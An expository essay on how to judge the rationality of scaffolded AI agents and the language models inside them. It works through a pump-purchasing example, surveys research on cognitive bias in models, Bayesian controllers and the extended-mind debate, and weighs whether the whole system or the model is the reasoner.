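# Rationality of scaffolded AI agents and of the language models inside them

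## What a scaffold adds to a language model, and what it means to reason well

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. On its own, it takes in a prompt and returns an output. An AI agent, such as one that repairs software or compares suppliers' offers, usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it repeatedly. Researchers assess how well agents reason and how well the models inside them reason, and the two assessments can differ.

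A call is one request to the model together with the model's output. The underlying model is the trained language model that answers the calls. The scaffold is the program that writes the model's prompts, stores results, runs tools and combines outputs. The model, scaffold and tools together make up the system. A configuration is one particular model in one particular scaffold with a given set of tools and settings, so swapping the model or adding a calculator creates a new configuration.

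### One purchase, handled five ways

Suppose a firm needs 1,000 pumps by June 1 and has three offers. Alder charges $50,000 and always delivers on time. Birch charges $46,000 and is late one time in five. Cedar charges $44,000 and is late half the time. A late delivery costs the firm $10,000 in lost production.

A single call involves hardly any scaffold. The program pastes the offers into a prompt, sends it and prints the reply, perhaps "Cedar", the offer that looks cheapest. The model may write out intermediate steps before its answer (a "chain of thought"), and reasoning models are trained to do this at length, but this still happens within one call, and nothing outside the model checks the arithmetic.

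*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) instead puts the model in a loop, where it can output a thought or an action. A thought has no effect on the outside world and is only added to the text the model reads at the next step. An action goes to a tool, and the tool's result, called an observation, is added to that text too. In the supplier example, the model might first write that price alone is not enough to choose a supplier, then request Cedar's delivery record. The scaffold fetches the record, adds it to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model issues a finishing action that names a supplier.

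In the experiments, Google's PaLM-540B, with its weights frozen, used a simple Wikipedia interface as its tool. The loop scored 60.9% on a fact-checking test, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without tools. It did slightly worse on questions that require combining several articles, scoring 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Researchers disagree about why such loops help when they do. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on sequential tasks, such as a text-based household game, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the task.

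For a majority vote, the scaffold sends the same prompt many times and takes the answer that most calls gave. Each call runs without access to the others. The answers differ because the model draws each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The method goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical gain, in which PaLM-540B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples.

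Self-critique means asking a model to review and revise its own earlier output. *Self-Refine* (2023) prompts the same model for a draft, then for feedback on the draft, then for a revision based on the feedback. It repeats the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. In the pump case, the feedback might be that the draft didn't account for late deliveries, or it might be praise for the low price.

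In a debate, several calls or agents read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) tested this on six tasks. If two copies start with Cedar and one with Birch, the two may switch to Birch after the exchange, or the one may give in and switch to Cedar.

Many agents mix these procedures, so they need a controller, the part of the scaffold that decides which model or tool to call next and when to stop. Yao and colleagues used a very simple one. If no answer won at least half of the sampled votes, the program abandoned the vote and started the loop of thoughts and actions. This rule affects the final answer even though it isn't part of the model's weights.

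### The norms

According to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), economists traditionally expect a rational agent to make choices that maximise expected utility and to update its beliefs on new evidence using Bayes' law, a rule of probability theory. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions as necessary but not sufficient for rationality: grounding in fact, logical consistency, invariance to irrelevant context, and preferences that can be put in order. Calibration, familiar from weather forecasting, should be considered alongside these conditions.

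| Norm | What it requires | A breach in the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Beliefs do not contradict one another | "Cedar cannot deliver before July", followed by a recommendation of Cedar for June |
| Probabilistic coherence | Degrees of belief obey the laws of probability | A 20% chance that Birch is late and a 90% chance that it is on time |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the reasoner is right | Only half the deliveries rated "80% likely to be on time" arrive on time |
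| Stable preferences | The options have one ranking, without circles | Alder over Birch, Birch over Cedar, Cedar over Alder |
| Indifference to irrelevant wording | The same facts lead to the same choice | Birch wins when "on time in 80% of cases" and loses when "late in 20%" |
| Expected utility | The choice has the highest value after weighting each outcome by its probability | Cedar, on price alone |

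The last row requires adding each option's price to its expected cost of lateness. For Birch, that is 46,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = $48,000. The total is $49,000 for Cedar and $50,000 for Alder, so a firm that cares only about average cost should take Birch. A firm that especially wants to avoid a bad month could still take Alder without breaking the norm, because utility need not increase in proportion to money.

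Coherence means that a reasoner's beliefs, probabilities and preferences do not contradict one another. A coherent system can still be wrong, for example by believing that Cedar is never late when it sometimes is.

Bini and colleagues use a test of indifference to wording from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip on losing $1,000. In both versions, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first version and gamble in the second.

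### Outcome and process

One can apply these norms to the answer or to how the system reached it. A model that names Birch because Birch came second in the list has the right answer for a bad reason, and a model that calculates carefully from an outdated delivery record can get the wrong answer. Yao and colleagues checked by hand 50 right answers from their loop and 50 from plain chain-of-thought reasoning. They found faulty logic or made-up facts in the reasoning for 3 of the first set (6%) and 7 of the second (14%). With so few cases, the comparison between the two methods is weak, but these cases show that a score for correct answers can hide bad reasoning.

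The process is also harder to observe. The text a model writes before its answer may not record what produced the answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which hints swayed models, but the models left those hints out of their written reasoning. A scaffold adds a second process, the sequence of calls and tool results, which engineers can log exactly. Anyone who judges rationality by process therefore has to decide which of the two to inspect.

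### Systematic bias and noise

Systematic bias is error in the same direction each time a question is asked. Noise is error that varies from one call to the next and averages out. Suppose the full expected cost of Birch's offer is $48,000, and two models each estimate it five times. In thousands of dollars, Model P answers 52, 51, 53, 52 and 52, and Model Q answers 42, 54, 48, 50 and 46.

Individual answers from P and Q are about equally inaccurate, with an average squared error of 16.4 for P and 16 for Q. P's error is nearly all bias, since its answers miss by 4 on average, which contributes 16, and their variance adds only 0.4. Q's error is all variance. Averaging the five answers therefore gives 52 for P, which is still off by 4, and 48 for Q, which is correct. Five real answers would rarely average to exactly the right value, but the average of unbiased answers tends to get closer to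 it as their number grows.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this split between bias and variance in real models, usually from at least 30 answers per question. In one experiment, they collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question of a difficult science test and averaged the model's stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias didn't change. They also found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Agents often do both, so a scaffold might have a lot of variance to average away. But Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is often impractical once an agent acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world and try again.

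A related limit on voting is correlated error, the tendency of several calls to be wrong on the same questions. A standard measure of the loss is the effective number of independent votes, which is how many fully independent voters would be as useful as the correlated ones. For twenty-one calls to one model, that number may be far below twenty-one.

"Bias" here describes behaviour. As *CogBias* (2026) cautions, a pattern in a model's answers can resemble a human bias without having the same cause.

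### What tests of single calls have found

Bini and colleagues put sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of about the same generation and an older one. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy. Each model answered each question 100 times, and the researchers sorted the answers into rational, human-like (wrong in the way most people are) and other.

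Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. The corresponding counts were eight and four for Claude 3 Opus, eight and three for GPT-4, and five and three for Llama 3 70B. The newer large models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older models to answer a belief question rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Large models differed from their smaller counterparts in the same directions, by 24 points on belief questions and 33 points on preference questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computation improve their grasp of statistics, but they did not test either idea.

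Many of these errors hardly varied. On the Kahneman–Tversky pair, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer all 100 times, while Llama 3 70B always gave the rational one. Such consistent errors are bias in the sense of Model P, and a vote among a model's repeated answers would not correct them.

Telling the models to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 on questions about beliefs. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with advice to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share on three risk questions by about 29 points. This drop fits a suggestion in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) that models copy human behaviour even from texts that label it as biased, including scientific papers.

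In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, collecting about 2.9 million answers. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, filled in each one with 25 sets of specifics and wrote every version at five levels of detail. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Larger models were generally less biased, though the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters. More detailed prompts reduced availability bias (judging by whatever comes easily to mind) by up to 14.9 points, but they made models more likely to blame a person's character for behavior that circumstances might explain.

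These percentages depend on what the researchers count as an error, and the two teams count differently. In the Kahneman–Tversky pair, Bini and colleagues treat choosing the safe option both times as rational and classify gambling both times as "other", although a risk-loving agent could gamble both times and still maximise expected utility. Knipper and colleagues illustrate one of the biases they study with a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average, and they count the safe choice as biased. A cautious reasoner could therefore pass the first test and fail the second without changing its preferences.

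Results for newer models are mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the old bias-related errors on classic tests. Kraishan gave 30 managerial scenarios to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that irrelevant features still affected their answers considerably. An irrelevant number pulled estimates towards itself in every model, by 16% of the answer scale on average. Gain-or-loss framing moved answers by a third of the scale, in the opposite direction to its effect on humans. More reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce either effect. The exact sizes are uncertain because each bias was tested with five scenarios. The two findings are compatible, since the classic questions and their solutions may well have been in the models' training data.

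### Whose rationality?

All these tests describe a situation to a model and record its answer. Using them to predict what an agent will do requires scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's answers to described scenarios carry over to its behaviour as an agent.

In the pump example, a single call might recommend Cedar while the same model, run in a loop with delivery records and a calculator, recommends Birch. Whether the reasoner made a mistake depends on what counts as the reasoner. On one view it is the whole system, so the norms apply to the loop's final recommendation, whatever the individual calls contained. On another it is the underlying model, and the records and calculator helped it as a ledger helps a clerk, by improving the purchase without improving the clerk's judgment. The third view denies that either the model or agents built on it have a rationality that can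 be assessed in general. Each configuration has to be assessed separately, and a verdict on the one that picked Cedar need not hold for the one that picked Birch.

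## The view that the whole system is the reasoner

According to this view, the norms of belief and choice apply to the model, scaffold and tools taken together. The simplest argument for it is that those norms govern how a reasoner responds to evidence and what it then does, and in an agent, the whole system responds and acts. When an agent buys pumps, for example, the delivery records arrive through a tool, the scaffold stores them, and the loop ends with an order that commits the firm's money, all without changing the model's weights.

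A model with fixed weights also carries nothing from one call to the next unless the scaffold puts it in the prompt. Suppose one call reads Cedar's delivery record and recommends Birch, while another sees only the prices and recommends Cedar. Each recommendation may be sensible given its prompt. They amount to a contradiction only in something that had both the prices and the record, and the system had both. (Committees raise a similar puzzle, since each member can be consistent while the committee's verdicts conflict.)

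*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", or scaffold. It notes that the combination can have a capacity the bare model lacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, adding explicit steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The book also surveys the evidence about cognition in bare models and in agents. For agents, almost all of this evidence is behavioural, and there are few studies of internal representations and mechanisms. Anyone assessing a whole system today therefore has to rely on its behaviour and the log of its calls.

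### A controller with explicit beliefs

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn the view into a design proposal. They argue that a language model doesn't need to be Bayesian, but that the controller should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In their design, the controller treats the models and tools as black boxes and keeps its own probabilities about the task.

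One reason for this division is that a model's probabilities concern the next piece of text. A model can assign the next word a probability close to 1 while it remains unclear whether the code it is writing works. It can also split its probability between two wordings of an answer that it gives every time. Papamarkou and colleagues also cite experiments in which pretrained models violated conditions that Bayesian predictions should meet. For example, changing the order of interchangeable observations should not change the prediction. Making the model itself Bayesian would mean maintaining a probability distribution over its parameters, which has so far required too much computation for large models.

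Their main example is a system that writes code. The controller's belief state is a probability that the current draft will pass all its tests. It starts from a prior, perhaps the success rate on earlier tasks, and treats each message from a model or tool as a noisy sensor reading. An observation model, learned from past tasks, gives the probability of such a message if the code is good and if it is faulty. The controller then updates as follows:

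new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × (probability of the message if y is true)^α

Here y is either "the code passes" or "the code fails", and ∝ means the controller rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. The exponent α is a reliability weight for the message's source. With α = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and a smaller α weakens the message's effect.

Suppose the prior probability that the code is good is 0.7, and the system can call a language model to review it. This reviewer approves 90% of good code and 30% of faulty code. An approval is three times as likely for good code, so it raises the odds that the code is good from 7:3 to 7:1, a probability of 87.5%. A rejection is seven times as likely for faulty code, so it lowers the probability to 25%. If the reviewer's weight is 0.5, an approval multiplies the odds by the square root of 3 instead of by 3, and the probability rises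 to about 80%.

The weights can be based on each source's track record. In one scheme that Papamarkou and colleagues describe, a source loses more weight the less probability its messages gave to what happened. Suppose one source's messages gave the actual outcomes of two tasks probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. At the scheme's simplest setting, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A second source that gave the same outcomes 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.24. Their shares of the total are 75% and 25%, which the controller scales into values of α.

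Beliefs alone don't settle what to do, so the controller also needs costs. Suppose that releasing faulty code costs 10, that rewriting the code costs 4 and always fixes it, and that a perfect test costs 1. With a 0.7 probability that the code is correct, the options compare like this:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Rewrite now | 4 |
| Test first, then release if the code passes and rewrite if it fails | 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 |

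The controller should buy the test. Excluding the test's price, the last option costs 1.2, which is 1.8 less than the best option without a test. That difference is the value of information, so the test is worth buying at any price below 1.8. The reviewer is worth less because it makes mistakes. Releasing a draft it approves has an expected cost of 1.25, and rewriting one it rejects costs 4. It approves 72% of drafts, so the average cost is 2.02 and its opinion is worth at most 0.98.

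Papamarkou and colleagues apply the same rule to a discussion among agents about the cause of a software outage. The possible causes are a memory leak, a timing error and a change in an outside service. The controller updates the probability of each as agents report on logs and recent code changes. It can stop when one cause passes a confidence threshold, or call in a human operator if none does. Calculating exactly whether to continue would require considering every possible sequence of later messages and decisions, so they suggest looking one step ahead or learning an estimate of the benefit.

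The rule gives a precise meaning to the claim that a system chose badly, even if the system has no explicit controller. An observer who can estimate the probabilities and costs from the log can tell that a system is wasting money if it regularly pays 2 for the test above, whichever component chose to run it.

Papamarkou and colleagues require coherence at the level at which people evaluate the decisions. They compare the arrangement to a human brain, whose workings are complicated although the person still makes a single choice. So the controller need not be the reasoner, with the language model as its instrument, even though the comparison with sensors invites that reading. The controller also depends on the components around it. Its figures of 90% and 30% describe one particular reviewer, and without a reviewer or some other source of messages it could never move from its prior.

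So far this is an argument for a design, and the paper offers worked patterns but no experiment comparing such a controller with ordinary prompting. Papamarkou and colleagues concede there is little evidence that prompted agents perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities, especially on short tasks where errors are easy to correct. They expect the controller to do better when tasks are long, stakes are high and there are many tools to choose from.

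### Confident errors in a coherent controller

A Bayesian controller can follow its rules perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose it asks the same reviewer three times and gets three approvals. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 each time and reaches 63 to 1, a probability of 98.4%. But if the reviewer makes the same mistakes on every call, the second and third approvals add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 87.5%, where it was after the first. A perfect test is worth 0.75 at 87.5% but only about 0.09 at 98.4%, so if the test's price falls to 0.5, the overconfident controller will skip a test it should buy.

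An observation model can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the tasks change. Suppose the reviewer approved 30% of faulty code in the past but approves 60% of it on a new kind of task. One approval now justifies a belief of only about 78%, but the controller still updates to 87.5%. At 78%, the test is worth 1.33, more than its original price of 1, but the controller will release the code without it. Critics can say that the design has moved the hard problem of judging uncertainty into the observation model without solving it.

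Papamarkou and colleagues raise both problems themselves. They recommend handling a faulty observation model by checking predictions against measured outcomes and recalibrating as new results arrive. When the checks show a source has drifted, the controller should give that source less weight, decline to answer or pass the decision to a person. They suggest handling dependence between messages by conditioning on the earlier messages, adding a variable for errors the calls share, or lowering α. For the three identical approvals, a weight of one third on each gives exactly 87.5%.

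That weight is correct only because the calls in the example agree completely. For three independent reviewers, it would discard most of the evidence. The scheme based on past records won't find the right weight by itself either, because it scores each source separately. It gives two reviewers that always miss the same bugs the same weights as two equally accurate reviewers that miss different ones. The controller would need data on how often the reviewers fail together, and Papamarkou and colleagues list pooling dependent evidence as an open research problem.

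These are serious objections to trusting such a controller, but they don't show that the system is the wrong thing to assess. If anything, the three approvals support the view. Each review may be a reasonable reading of the code, and we would miss the mistake of counting them as three separate pieces of evidence if we assessed only single calls.

### Otto's notebook and an agent's memory file

Someone could accept everything so far and still say that only the model thinks, just as one can judge a company by the rules of decision theory without believing that its filing cabinets think. A bolder defence of the system view draws on *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that human thinking can include things outside the body.

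Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button that rotates it on the screen. A quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to choose it, and about 1,000 milliseconds mentally. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, so the physical movement helps solve the problem. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They ask why rotation on the screen isn't part of the player's thinking if rotation by the implant is.

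Their answer rests on the parity principle, the principle that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily count it as thinking were it to happen inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and also goes to 53rd Street. Even before she recalled the address, Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds a pointless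 step to every explanation of what he does, as if one explained Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street, so the twin goes there. They hold that the two men have different beliefs even though nothing inside their bodies differs.

The case also applies to agents. Suppose a purchasing agent's memory file records that Cedar delivers late half the time, and the agent chooses Birch. A second agent has the same model and scaffold, but its file wrongly lists Cedar as always on time, and it chooses Cedar. If the files count as part of the reasoners, the two agents have different beliefs although their models are identical. The second agent's choice is also rational given its false belief, because Cedar's expected cost is then $44,000 and Birch's is $48,000.

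Clark and Chalmers count only some written records as beliefs. They list four features that make Otto's case clear, and they consider the last one debatable.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An agent's memory file |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable use | He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Met if the scaffold adds the file to every prompt, doubtful if the model often acts without searching it |
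| Easy availability | He carries it everywhere | Met for a short file, but with a long one it depends on the search finding the right entry |
| Automatic endorsement | He trusts what he reads there | Depends on whether the model accepts the entry |
| Past endorsement | He wrote each entry because he accepted it | Met if the agent wrote the entry, not if an outsider changed the file |

Some memory files therefore meet the conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, and others fail several of them. Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases will be unclear. They ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but decline to give a general answer. The question matters in practice for an agent whose files other people can edit, because the answer determines whether to treat a planted entry as the system's own belief or as interference with it.

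Critics of the Otto case object that Otto has to perceive his notebook, while Inga has direct access to her memory. This objection is weaker for agents, because the model's reasoning from earlier calls returns to it as text in its prompt, just as stored notes and tool results do. If the notes don't count as part of the reasoner because they arrive as text, then the earlier reasoning doesn't count either.

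A code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes, fits the argument about processes better than the one about beliefs. A model can work out 46,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 in its chain of thought or send the calculation to the interpreter. If the written calculation is part of the reasoning, then by the parity principle the interpreter's calculation is too. Clark and Chalmers use long multiplication with pen and paper as a similar human example.

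They also consider the objection that a person's real mind is what the person can take anywhere, without pens or notebooks. They agree that this portable core is interesting, but they think what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, and a notebook can be. By that standard, an interpreter available on every run has a better claim to be part of the reasoner than one that an engineer switched on for a single task.

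Engineers have taken up part of this argument. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews agent design as moving work out of the model and into lasting structures around it. Memory stores hold facts across sessions, so the history doesn't have to fit in a limited prompt. "Skills" are reusable written procedures, so the model doesn't have to improvise a long task each time. Protocols fix the format of the model's exchanges with tools and other agents. The scaffold brings the three together. When an agent adds a feature to a large body of code, for instance, memory supplies the project's background, skills supply its conventions, and the scaffold checks the results and handles failures, while the model stays unchanged.

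Zhou and colleagues take their explanation from Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts, the objects people use to help them think. A shopping list replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it, without improving anyone's memory. In the same way, a memory file lets a model find a fact it would otherwise have to produce from its weights.

This explanation only partly supports the system view. The whole system still has to solve the original problem, and it now does so more reliably. But if the file works by giving the model an easier problem, the model itself may be no more able than before, as a defender of the model view would say. Zhou and colleagues don't take sides. They cite Clark and Chalmers for the idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, and they expressly avoid stronger claims about what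 a mind is.

### Whether a connected tool takes part in the thinking

The best-known attack on the extended mind is Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They argue that it is a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, to infer that an object is part of a thinker's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. They point out that a pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because it is coupled to a mathematician, and that the nerve cells that control a muscle aren't part of the muscle. A code interpreter could likewise be essential to an agent's success without being part of its reasoning.

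Adams and Aizawa say that a defender of the extended mind needs a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes any process a case of thinking. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, doesn't come from social convention. It must also involve the right kind of causal process, and they argue that brains handle information by different principles from DVD players, phones and other devices. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017), which defends the extended mind, explains that Adams and Aizawa accept extended thinking as a logical possibility but deny that it actually happens.

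In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark answers that the dispute consists largely of misunderstandings and that the charge of fallacy doesn't undermine his argument. In a central part of his reply, quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he finds it almost unintelligible to call a single part of a thinking system "cognitive", whether the part is a pencil or a neuron. A single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does, but nobody concludes that neurons play no part in thinking.

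This reply answers the joke better than it meets the demand behind it. Neurons and muscles show that close interaction isn't enough, so a defender still has to say which connections count. Clark and Chalmers's criterion is the role that a resource plays in guiding action. Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher propose a stricter criterion in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its representations mean. It is unclear how to test an agent for that. An agent that notices a conflict between its memory file and a new delivery record, and corrects the file, seems closer to meeting the criterion than one that repeats whatever it retrieves.

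An interpreter fails the standard that Adams and Aizawa set, because its symbols get their meaning from human convention, but a language model may fail it too. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the field remains divided on whether models understand language at all. In a 2022 survey they cite, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. If the model does fail, then neither it nor the whole system thinks by this standard, and the objection gives no reason to call the model the reasoner instead of the system.

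The difference in causal processes better supports drawing the line around the model. An interpreter executes exact instructions and works nothing like a neural network. The memory file is a less clear case, because once the scaffold has put an entry in the prompt, the model processes it like the rest of the text there.

Automatic endorsement also raises a different problem. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss people who use language models as aids to thinking. They report that Clark himself, writing with two colleagues in 2025, saw a convergence between the extended mind and models that retrieve documents. But Margondai and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a model's output the way Otto trusts his notebook, without checking it, because models are often overconfident. So a person who uses a model well consults it, and it doesn't become part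 of the person's mind.

The same conflict arises inside an agent. Papamarkou and colleagues want the controller to discount every message according to its source's record, while the extended mind argument works best when the system accepts what its files and tools return. Better checking therefore improves an agent's decisions but makes the agent a weaker example of an extended mind. The conflict is milder under a later version of Clark's condition, which Adams and Aizawa quote. That version requires only that people accept the information more or less automatically and trust it about as much as a clear memory. A controller could meet this condition by giving a well-tested file a weight close to 1, but an unreliable reviewer would still be something the system consults rather than part of its mind.

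## The view that the language model is the reasoner

On the opposing view, the norms of rationality apply only to the language model, and the agent's files, tools and vote counts are things the model uses. Defenders of this view can argue that the agent's judgements all come from the model. When the purchasing agent requests a delivery record, interprets it and names a supplier, the same weights produce all three outputs. Between calls, the scaffold only selects and arranges the text that the model reads next.

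Defenders can use this to answer the earlier case, in which one call recommends Cedar based on the prices and another recommends Birch based on the delivery record. A clerk who gives two answers because his manager gave him different papers hasn't contradicted himself, and the fault is in how the office is run. On this view, a model is incoherent only if it gives conflicting answers to prompts that contain the same facts.

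The other components also don't respond to reasons. Suppose eleven calls to the model return Cedar and ten return Birch. A vote counter returns Cedar even if only the ten Birch answers took the late deliveries into account. A calculator returns 48,000 for 46,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 whether or not the 0.2 is out of date. If someone points out the problem, the model may change its answer, but the calculator can't take the objection as input. If rationality consists in responding well to reasons, only the model can be rational or irrational.

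The Bayesian controller is a harder case because it does weigh evidence, though by a rule that its designers fixed. When the reviewer in the earlier example became less reliable, the controller kept giving its judgments the same weight. A critic could reply that a model with frozen weights also follows a fixed rule. The difference would then be the range of evidence each can take into account, which for a model includes almost anything that someone can put into words.

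### Faults that a scaffold inherits

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that an agent can't overcome the limits of its model. They trace four faults, which they call pathologies, to the way language models work. Memory, tools and planning modules reduce the effects of these faults, but each still depends on the model reading and writing text.

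| Fault | What it means | What a scaffold adds | Why the fault persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statelessness | The model keeps no record of earlier calls | A memory store | The record is only more text in the prompt, and the next output can still contradict it |
| Stochasticity | The same prompt can produce different outputs | Planning steps and lower temperature | The model still samples each plan, and one contradictory word can unravel it |
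| Semantic sensitivity | A small change of wording can change the output a lot | Tools with strict input formats | The model still chooses the tool from text, so rewording or a planted instruction can trigger the wrong action |
| Linguistic intermediation | The model receives descriptions of the world, never the world itself | Tools that fetch data and act | Results come back as text, which can be ambiguous or leave things out |

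Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies are inconsistent too. They answer that a person remains the same person however anyone describes them, and that a company's identity rests on stable legal practice, while an agent's apparent identity can change with the wording of its prompt. They also suspect that a scaffold strict enough to remove the faults would remove the flexibility that makes language models useful.

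Perrier and Bennett's argument is conceptual and includes no experiments of their own. It only partly supports the model view. They ask whether an agent is a single, continuing thing to which one can attribute goals and plans at all, and their doubts apply at least as strongly to a bare model, which has no memory or tools. A defender of the model view can use the claim that an agent's faults originate in the model, but has to argue separately that the model is the reasoner.

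Scaffolding can also remove a fault from a system while leaving it in the model. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in one chess competition came from illegal moves. For each of 145 text-based games, they had the model write a program that checks a proposed move and prompts the model for another if the move is illegal. In new test games, every move that passed the checks was legal. The model's weights hadn't changed, so it could still propose illegal moves, but the system no longer made them. Whether the fault persisted depends on whether one is assessing the model or the system, so the persistence of faults in a model can't by itself show that the model is the right thing to assess.

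### Reasoning that belongs to the designer

Suppose an engineer calculates that a test is worth buying whenever it costs less than 1.8 and writes that rule into a controller. The agent then buys tests sensibly for years. A defender of this view would say that the engineer did the reasoning once and the agent has been following the resulting rule. On this argument, a well-designed scaffold can make a system's choices look more rational without adding a rational agent.

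Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, came close to isolating the designer's contribution. They had a strong "builder" model write a scaffold for a weaker "target" model, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A typical question is where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. The builder had 195 labelled questions to study and practise on, and the researchers then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. The builder could use any method, including better prompts, voting, or code that answered questions directly.

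The study comprised 72 runs, with eight builder models (one at four levels of reasoning effort) working in three coding environments. In 57 runs the target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It scored 48.8% with a plain prompt and averaged 76.3% with a scaffold, and all 57 scaffolds raised its score. With the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, it scored 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a scaffold.

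Much of this improvement came from code rather than from the target. In 18 runs, Qian and colleagues could tell which answers came from code and which from GPT-5.4-mini. The share from code ranged from 10% to 100%, and runs with a higher share tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In the run with the highest share, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that answered essentially every question, and the system scored 87.9%. It would be odd to credit GPT-5.4-mini with that score. The correlation is weaker evidence, because strong builders write both more of this code and better code.

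Qian and colleagues conclude that scaffolding reallocates reasoning capability rather than replacing it. The builder works out the task's structure once and writes it into the program, and the target model handles the cases that no rule covers. Code answered about 94% of questions on the most regular of the four tests but only 36% on the one built around free-form dialogue. Even the eight best scaffolds had trouble with deeply nested beliefs (what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol believes), especially when a character was lying.

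They also suggest that scaffolds recover ability the target already has but fails to use, because gains were largest where the target had scored lowest. That pattern is poor evidence for latent ability, because a low starting score leaves more room for any improvement, including one made by code that never calls the target.

Two other results fit the claim that a scaffold doesn't respond to reasons. Builders that relied on fixed rules had the least consistent results, since one logical error could lower the score by tens of points on a test of more than a thousand questions. A person applying a bad rule might notice after a few absurd answers. Scaffolds also lowered the score of the stronger target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 9 of 20 comparisons, each of one builder on one test, even though they raised its average from 76.1% to 87.1%. Most of the drops were on tests where the model already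 did well.

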